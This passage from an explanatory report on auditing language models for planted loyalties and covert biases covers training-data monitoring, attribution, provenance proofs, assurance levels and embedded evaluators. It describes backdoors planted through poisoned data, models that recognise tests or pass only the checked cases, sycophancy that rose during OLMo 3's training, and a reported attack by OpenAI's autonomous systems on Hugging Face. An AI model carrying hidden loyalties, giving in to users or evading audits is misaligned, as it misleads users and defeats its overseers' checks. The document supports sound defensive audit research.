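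The zero on the left means that extra information can't hurt an ideal investigator, who can always ignore it. But AuditBench's agent wasn't ideal, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3% with honesty steering, even though the tool also showed it the model's ordinary answers. This drop reflects how the agent used the tool. It doesn't show that white-box access is worth less than black-box access, because an auditor with the weights can also use every black-box technique.

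AuditBench is better evidence about how to spend a limited budget. A small investigator model usually gained more from writing more varied prompts than from reading the output of the available interpretability tools. But an outside auditor who has only a chat window can't use the three best techniques, so the relevant comparison for them is the 35.5% for chat alone.

Damage to the test models may also explain some of the white-box tools' poor results. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a method that preserved more of their general abilities. The logit lens improved most on the models whose abilities had recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that results from badly damaged models may not apply to working products.

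None of these trials used an investigator as capable as the leading models of late 2026. A stronger investigator could probably write varied prompts without a helper, and would be more likely to see why a feature for parties matters in a conversation about groceries. It is unclear whether black-box or white-box tools would gain more from a stronger investigator.

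## Can inspecting the training data catch what prompts miss?

All the tools in those trials examined the finished model. An auditor with outside-the-box access can also read the examples it was trained on. Suppose the supermarket's fine-tuning set contains 60,000 customer conversations, and in 600 of them somebody is expecting guests. If the assistant recommends Marlo Cola in 420 of those 600, the auditor can see the preference in the text. That text is the same whoever reads it, whereas the model's answers can depend on the activation condition and on whether the model detects a test.

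### Reading a random sample

The simplest method is to have another language model, called a monitor, rate how worrying each training example looks. A person then reads the examples rated most worrying. Lamerton and Roger tried this on their three diluted models' training data, which mixed planted conversations with ordinary ones from real chatbot users. For each mix, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 random conversations from 1 (completely fine) to 5 (very concerning). Its instructions did not mention loyalties or politicians.

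| Planted share of the mix | Planted conversations expected in 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Planted ones among those | Planted ones probably missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 | 7 or 8 |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The last column is an estimate, because Lamerton and Roger reported how many of the flagged conversations were planted but not how many planted ones the monitor missed. Some of the missed ones may have received a 4. Even so, the monitor did much better than the handwritten prompts without being given the politician's name. Those prompts drew only 2 revealing answers out of 450 from these three models, even when the auditor knew the name.

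Across the three mixes, the monitor gave the top score to 9 of about 22 planted conversations (41%) and 6 of about 278 ordinary ones (2%). Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged sample is enough to start an investigation, even at the lowest planted share. That is reasonable if the investigation starts with a person reading three conversations, one of which urges violence on behalf of a politician. But a flag alone is weak evidence, because at a false alarm rate of 2%, the monitor would flag at least one conversation in about 89% of 100-conversation samples that contained nothing planted. At the lowest planted share, it would flag no planted conversation in about a quarter of 100-conversation samples.

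These planted examples were also unusually easy to recognise. A conversation in which the shopping assistant suggests Marlo Cola for a party would probably get a 1. To find a bias like that, the auditor could have the monitor label each conversation with the customer's situation and the recommended brand, then look for combinations that are too common.

An auditor can measure how much a monitor misses by slipping known bad examples into the data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends this partly because it can also reveal that someone has tampered with the monitor.

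### When planted examples are rarer

As with rare answers, an auditor has to read about 3/p examples to have a 95% chance of seeing a planted one, where p is the share of examples that are planted. An auditor using a monitor that recognises only 41% of planted examples has to check more, and the monitor will also flag some clean examples.

| Planted share | Samples to read to meet one | Samples a monitor must read to flag one | Ordinary samples it flags meanwhile |
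|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 730 | 16 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7,300 | 160 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 73,000 | 1,600 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 7.3 million | 160,000 |

For fine-tuning data, the auditor can often check every item instead of sampling. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire spent $500 to have GPT-5-mini rate a fine-tuning set of 378,000 items. At that price, a monitor could read the supermarket's 60,000 conversations for about $80. Reading everything also makes patterns visible. If 3.125% of the 60,000 conversations were planted, the monitor would flag about 770 of the planted ones and 1,250 ordinary ones. An auditor who sorted the flagged conversations by the person they mention would find the same politician in more than a third.

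Planted documents are harder to find in the general text that developers use for the first stage of training. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, and cite an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. If the larger model's training documents had the same average length, 250 would be about one in 350 million. An auditor reading at random would need to read around a billion documents to find one, and a monitor with a 2% false alarm rate would flag nearly two billion harmless documents if it read them all. They add that if three parts in a million of the text were planted, even a filter that caught 99.9% of it could let through enough to create a backdoor.

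A covert bias may leave more evidence in the training data than a backdoor. Lamerton and Roger's fixed-trigger backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples, while the loyalty they trained needed a file of about 60,000 conversations to reach a rate of 70%. They attribute the difference to the loyalty being a more complex behaviour. Someone with better data might need fewer examples, though.

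### Searching for a topic and tracing an answer

An auditor who suspects a particular bias can search the data for it instead of sampling. A keyword search for "guests" and "party" takes seconds, and a search by meaning would also find "my in-laws are coming on Saturday". The auditor can then count how often each brand is recommended. Banerjee and Aarne think this kind of targeted search is more tractable than filtering for anything bad, but they list as an open problem whether it can reliably find the examples responsible for a behaviour.

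Tracing starts from a suspicious answer and ranks the training examples by how much each one probably contributed to it. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a test on OLMo 2, an open model whose makers published its training data and intermediate versions. One stage of its training used pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as preferred. After that stage, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, if they came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

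The researchers took prompts on which the earlier version refused and the later one complied. They averaged the activations over each answer, subtracted the earlier version's from the later one's, and averaged the results over all the prompts to get a direction $v$ for the change in behaviour. For each training pair $d$, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one, which gave a direction $u_d$. The score of the pair is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

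$$s_d=\frac{v\cdot u_d}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert u_d\rVert}$$

A pair with a high score pushes the model towards the behaviour. In the five pairs with the highest scores, the preferred answer complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

A high score doesn't prove that an example caused the harmful behaviour, so the researchers changed the data and retrained the model. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%, and swapping their preferred and rejected labels reduced it by 78%. The largest reduction, 84%, came from removing the data written by four of the 20 models that had supplied answers. Scoring the whole set cost about $30, compared with $320 for a method based on gradients and $500 for the judge model, though the other two methods did better when the researchers removed only a few pairs.

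*Concept Influence* (2026) describes a method that traces a behaviour through a general concept instead of a single test answer, so the results depend less on shared wording. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) presents one that can point to individual phrases within a training document.

An auditor could compare the shopping assistant's answers about guests with the base version's answers to the same questions, then score the fine-tuning conversations against the difference. But this requires a suspicious answer to start from, and an auditor who has missed the activation condition doesn't have one. Goodfire also tried grouping arbitrary prompts with similar training pairs. One group showed that the model had become more likely to comply with harmful requests, but the researchers do not claim that this would have identified the role of the format instruction.

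*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single attribution method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports a desired claim. The auditor, not the developer, should therefore choose the methods, and should do so before seeing the results.

### A bias without bad examples

Goodfire's method failed on OLMo 3, a later model from the same family. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied how often OLMo 3 abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during training on preferred and rejected answers, although nobody intended this.

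A pattern search of the training data for the cause of the behaviour found only 11 conversations in which a user corrected a fact, and the model didn't give up a correct answer in any of them. A judge model rated the preferred answers as agreeing with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%). Removing the 60,000 pairs that Goodfire's method ranked highest did not reduce the behaviour.

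The result depended on which models had written the answers. In about half of the data, one large model had written all the preferred answers and one small model all the rejected ones, and the large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. A model trained on those pairs alone gave in 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, the rate was 0.6%. They then trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of source models. About three-quarters of the variation in how often the trained models gave in was explained by $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ is the rate for the model that wrote the preferred answers and $s_R$ is the rate for the one that wrote the rejected answers.

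One model can pass a trait to another through training data that looks unrelated to the trait, and a monitor that reads such data one example at a time will find nothing wrong. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique for detecting such data. An inspection that finds nothing is therefore good evidence against a bias that would have to show in the training examples, but weak evidence against one that came from the model that wrote them.

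Blank and colleagues' result also suggests that if another language model wrote the supermarket's fine-tuning conversations, an auditor who knows which model it was could check for a bias by asking that model what to serve to guests. The auditor would still have to think of that question, and the experiments covered only one behaviour in models with 7 or 8 billion weights. But the list of source models was informative in both OLMo cases, and in the second it explained something that no search of the content could have explained.

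### Records of where the data came from

Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record the web address of each item of text taken from the web and the date they collected it. For text written by a model, developers should record which model wrote it. They should also log every filter and edit applied afterwards. To make later tampering detectable, they can store a hash of each file, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters a single character.

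In the supermarket's case, an auditor might learn from such a log that a marketing contractor supplied 500 party conversations a week before the assistant's release. The auditor would then know which conversations to read first, even if each of them looked normal. But if one engineer could change both the data and the log, the auditor could put little trust in the log. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend requiring several people to approve changes to the data and keeping the records in storage that nobody can overwrite. They concede that many such measures slow developers down, which discourages companies from adopting them. Data bought from outside suppliers is even harder to verify, because methods for a supplier to prove that its data is intact need further research.

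### Biases that come from a reward

Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model writes during training, so a bias can come from the scoring without appearing in the examples the developer prepared beforehand.

This happened with ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A reward meant to improve the chatbot's "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of the responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to the other personalities. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause, and employees noticed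 the same habit in that model.

Similarly, rewarding the shopping assistant for larger orders could train it to push party packs of Marlo Cola. An auditor would need to see the reward rules and a sample of the answers that scored well.

Tracing a behaviour to particular answers is much less reliable in this kind of training. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, used extra rewards to teach a small Qwen model to respond to one nonsense word with another, then tested whether tracing methods could find the training steps that contained the rewarded answers. The methods found these steps at more than four times the rate of chance. But ranking the steps by gradient size, which uses no information about the behaviour, did as well as or better than the best tracing method in two of three training runs. The tracing methods had mostly found the steps in which the model learned a lot,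 regardless of what it learned.

The results for individual answers were unstable. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, one model scored 0.62 with one set of generated answers and 0.53 with a fresh set. Nautiyal found one signal that held up in all three runs, measured at the nonsense word rather than over the whole answer. That could help an auditor who already knows which word to look at.

### Is this the data the developer used?

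A developer could remove the examples that caused the bias before showing an auditor the training data. For a small fine-tuned model, the auditor can check for this by training the base model on the data again. Training involves some randomness, so the retrained model won't match the original exactly, but it should have roughly the same preferences. If it recommends Marlo Cola to 30% of people with guests and the original does so to 70%, the auditor probably hasn't received all the data. Retraining a leading model would be far too expensive.

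Confidentiality is another obstacle, because training data can contain customers' conversations and trade secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about data without revealing the data, could help with both problems. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then request calculations on the hidden data, such as how many conversations mention both guests and Marlo. But they have to know what to calculate and can't browse for something odd. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) has the developer commit to the data before training starts, so the developer can't choose a cleaner set afterwards.

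Such proofs are slow. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a method that takes just under a second per training step for a model with 10 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Faster statistical methods check for signs that a model has memorised the declared data in the declared order. They can show that the developer used that data but can't reliably show that it used nothing else, and an auditor looking for a planted bias needs to know both.

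Liu and Sharma propose a system that covers both and needs less computation. At every training step, software records fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after, and adds them to a signed chain. It also reruns a random 1% of the steps to check that the declared data produces the recorded change. One undeclared step would usually escape the reruns, but the chance that 300 would all escape is about 5%. In tests, the system almost always detected added, removed and substituted data in any amount that earlier research had found sufficient to influence a model. It made training at most 19% slower for a model with 2 billion weights, the largest they tried.

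The fast version depends on a dishonest developer being unable to forge or alter the program that signs the record, even though that program runs on the developer's own machines. It also certifies only the training it recorded. If the supermarket built its assistant on a model that already favoured Marlo Cola, a valid certificate for the fine-tuning would not show where the preference came from.

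## How much access do auditors need, and how much do they get?

An auditor can read the shopping assistant's training data, compare the assistant with its base version, or search its activations only if the company that holds them agrees or a law compels it to give access. In 2024, Casper and colleagues named five limitations of audits that lack such access. Cathy O'Neil, who runs an algorithmic auditing company, replied a few weeks later on the blog mathbabe with *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She calls all five points wrong, but she accepts three as facts and denies only that they matter to an auditor.

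### Five limitations and O'Neil's replies

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box auditors, who have to guess which inputs matter, tend to miss failures that ordinary test sets don't cover, such as backdoors. The same problem applies to covert bias. O'Neil replies that auditors don't have to guess, because they can use whatever historical data a company or regulator supplies to see how the system treated actual people. That would work for the shopping assistant, whose customer logs contain plenty of parties. But Casper and colleagues would class those logs as outside-the-box access, so the two sides disagree less here than they seem to. Logs also can't show how a model would behave in a situation that hasn't happened yet, and none exist before release.

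Black-box results can also mislead, because a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. A developer who knows the tests can correct only the answers they check. O'Neil doesn't care about the reasoning as long as the system passes consistently, preferably on a whole battery of tests. Gemma's mortgage decisions would meet that standard, since they matched across races even though the model's activations differed. The standard is reasonable for a latent bias that never changes a decision. It offers less protection against a planted bias, because a model can pass the whole battery if none of the tests meets the condition that triggers the bias.

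The two sides agree that explanations of a model's decisions are often unreliable. Casper and colleagues note that the reasons language models give for their decisions often don't match how the models reached them. O'Neil thinks explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense and would test for harm instead.

Casper and colleagues' other two complaints are that black-box auditors can't study a system's parts separately and learn little about how to repair it. O'Neil answers that an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong, not where. An auditor paid for repairs would have an incentive to find problems, or to find only the repairable ones. Separating the two jobs is reasonable for most biases, but an auditor who suspects a secret loyalty also needs to know where the preference came from. If it came from the supermarket's system message, the supermarket is responsible,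 but if it came from the model's weights, suspicion falls on whoever trained the model.

The two sides disagree largely because they have different audits in mind. A hiring tool takes a limited set of facts about each applicant and produces a decision, which the employer records. The auditor knows which groups to compare and can count how many people in each got an interview. New York City requires bias audits of such tools, and O'Neil's approach suits those audits well. Casper and colleagues have the better case for general-purpose models, because these models answer questions about anything and a loyalty to a politician might not affect anyone until an election.

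They also claim that white-box access can provide evidence that a problem is absent, which no finite number of prompts can do without further assumptions. Their example is a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model would probably not be adjusting its answers to the user's views. Such evidence will seldom be available for covert bias. A useful shopping assistant has to notice that a customer is expecting guests, so finding that information in its activations wouldn't show whether it is biased. A classifier may also be too simple to detect information that is present.

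*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* offers some evidence that access matters. Three of the four teams in its auditing game found the model's hidden aim, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that the team that failed could only query the model. But the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which of the two they needed. In the AuditBench trials, extra white-box tools often didn't help.

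*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* takes a middle position and examines when an audit needs more than black-box access. It credits black-box audits with carrying less risk than deeper access and with producing results that are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. The second advantage is doubtful for models that can recognise a test.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit's readers need to know how much the auditor checked and how much the auditor took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this. The costs are the paper's own loose estimates.

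| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What the auditor still has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, including written reasoning and word probabilities; some internal documents | Most of what the company says is true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems, part of the training data, interviews with staff in several departments | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
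| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, the training data, internal communications about safety | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the designers |

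Brundage and colleagues describe access at AAL-1 as black-box, although the word probabilities make it grey-box.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice. Only some very recent assessments had reached it, and most outside assessments still relied on public products and public information. Companies that gave more access usually did so under private contracts and could influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible in early to mid-2026, once companies had ways to protect their intellectual property. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if investment began soon.

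The right level for finding a covert bias depends on who planted it. If a bribed engineer added the preference for Marlo Cola, the company's leaders would want to know. With their help, an AAL-2 auditor could read part of the training data, interview the engineer's colleagues and check that the audited model was the one customers used. But if the leaders had ordered the bias, they could choose which data the auditor saw. An AAL-3 auditor would be harder to fool, but would still depend on monitoring systems that the company might have compromised.

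AAL-4 is the only level meant to rule out significant deception by the company, because its auditors also test the monitoring. They inspect the hardware, attack the verification systems to look for weaknesses, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Several teams check the same facts without sharing tools or sources. Brundage and colleagues compare this process to verifying an arms control treaty. Even an AAL-4 audit would not prove that a model is free of bias. Complete and accurate training records can include data that passes on a bias even though no example looks suspicious, as happened with OLMo 3's tendency to give in to users.

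The levels also leave gaps. They apply to companies that develop the most advanced models, so they don't cover a supermarket that fine-tunes somebody else's model. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. Large developers also run many versions of their models, some made for particular customers. An auditor could correctly clear the main public version and miss a bias in a version made for one government department.

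### Deep access without a leak

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen. A thief with a model's weights could run it without its safeguards. Casper and colleagues describe several ways for auditors to work on the weights without taking them away.

One is a research interface. The auditor sends an analysis to the developer's servers, which run it and return the result. The interface needs careful design because some results reveal the weights indirectly. For example, the auditor might be able to reconstruct a set of weights from the product of those weights and the activations that feed into them. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure in which a developer can object to a particular request and someone else decides. In another version, the auditor writes tests using full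 access to a mock model and mock data, then submits the finished tests to run on the real ones. This version would suit a planned test, such as steering along a known direction, better than an open-ended search, in which the auditor uses each result to choose the next question.

Auditors can also work at the developer's offices on secured machines. There is a precedent in nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Confidentiality agreements and professional penalties can deter auditors from disclosing what they remember. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

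The auditor may also need to keep its tests secret, because a developer who can see them can train the model to pass them, which would defeat a search for covert bias. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor, can keep the developer from seeing the tests and the auditor from copying the model. Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tried this with software from OpenMined, a group that builds privacy tools, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

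### What evaluators get in late 2026

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes how outside evaluators often used to see only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. That began to change in September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, both promised independent evaluators access like an employee's.

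Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had begun to receive this access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR first studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews.

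METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR had the right to disclose this, and did so in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep confidential information from helping its competitors. METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold.

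OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four evaluators. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce, a research group that builds tools for examining AI, has six weeks to review the company's internal alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse model internals.

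The four receive different materials depending on their task. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list, which includes intermediate versions of models, source code, and training and evaluation data. An auditor with all of these could compare a model with its earlier versions and search the data for the cause of any difference.

Access to people is more restricted. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can't publish anything based on talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has declined to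 confirm something. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Under the current rules, an employee outside the approved list who suspected a colleague of planting a bias couldn't discuss it with Apollo in confidence.

These programmes go beyond AAL-1 in some respects, such as the training data OpenAI is making available, but only for the questions they cover. None has announced that it will look for loyalty to a person, company or government. Apollo's work comes closest, and might expose a loyalty that an engineer had secretly planted. It could miss one that the developer's own leaders wanted, because that loyalty wouldn't go against the developer's intentions.

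### What the law requires

The programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI depend on the companies' promises, whereas the EU's AI Act sets special legal obligations for the most advanced general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". A code of practice describes one way to meet these obligations. The European Commission notes that the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies that provide such models. A supermarket that buys an assistant would not normally be one of them.

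Companies that sign the code agree to have independent outside evaluators test their models. According to the article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator or if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The similarity requirement is a poor safeguard against covert bias because companies meet it partly through benchmark scores, and a model with a narrow planted loyalty can score the same as one without it.

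The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026. They include demanding information, obtaining access to models and recalling them. These powers let the regulator inspect a model even if its developer doesn't want to cooperate, but they don't give outside researchers the same right.

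*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and the time evaluators have to use both. Its lowest access level combines black-box access with minimal information, and its highest combines white-box access with comprehensive information. An evaluator with a model's weights but only two days to study them might learn less than one with a chat window, good information about the model, and two months.

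Some laws focus on the decision rather than the model. New York City's rule on hiring tools is one example, and European law may also entitle people harmed by an automated decision to an explanation. Someone refused the supermarket's store card might get an explanation, but if the model itself generated it, it might not give the real reason.

### When the bias serves whoever grants access

Suppose the supermarket's purchasing director secretly takes money from Marlo's maker and also commissions the audit. The director could limit the audit to whether the assistant quotes prices correctly, and the auditor would truthfully report that it does. The same problem arises when an AI company decides what outsiders may examine.

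Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic but received free use of the company's models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, still doubts METR's independence, because some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and it shares a building with some of them. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, which a bank can't do to its regulator.

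More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to control what they publish, have no other significant business with the company, and report directly to its board. They would let a company pay its evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings, and they want funding to continue after an unflattering report. Brundage and colleagues are stricter at AAL-3, where someone other than the audited company has to pay. They also want waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry jobs. Such rules would shrink the already small pool of qualified auditors.

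Governments can have the same conflict. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the US executive branch has good reason to look for models that favour an AI company or a foreign state, but little reason to look for ones that favour the executive branch itself. The executive branch also buys from AI companies, licenses the export of their chips and enforces competition law against them. In 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them, each worth up to $200 million. A company with these ties to the government may work out what officials would like without being asked.

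The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to set up an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress. AI companies might welcome this, because if an official asked them to hide a preference in a model, they could say that someone would find it. METR and Apollo are private, and the UK's AISI answers to another government, so the think tank overstates the problem when it says every institution able to evaluate leading models is part of the executive branch. A congressional evaluator could also have blind spots about the politicians who fund it, which is a reason to have more than one evaluator.

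Using several auditors helps most if their tools come from different sources. If an auditor asks one Claude model to judge whether another favours Anthropic, the judge may share the preference, so a judge from another developer would be safer. Auditors who all rely on judge models with the same blind spot may find little more than one auditor would alone. Four AAL-2 audits would cost $4 million or more, and each extra team with access to the weights could leak them. That risk is lower if only one or two teams handle the weights while the others work from records and answers.

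A buyer can also use models from several suppliers. A supermarket with two AI assistants could compare what they recommend to customers who are expecting guests, and a bias in one would reach only some of its customers. The supermarket would have to pay for both systems and secure customer data in each. This approach is a weaker defence against a bias that favours a government, because competing suppliers may all depend on the same officials for contracts and export licences, and so may all have the same bias.
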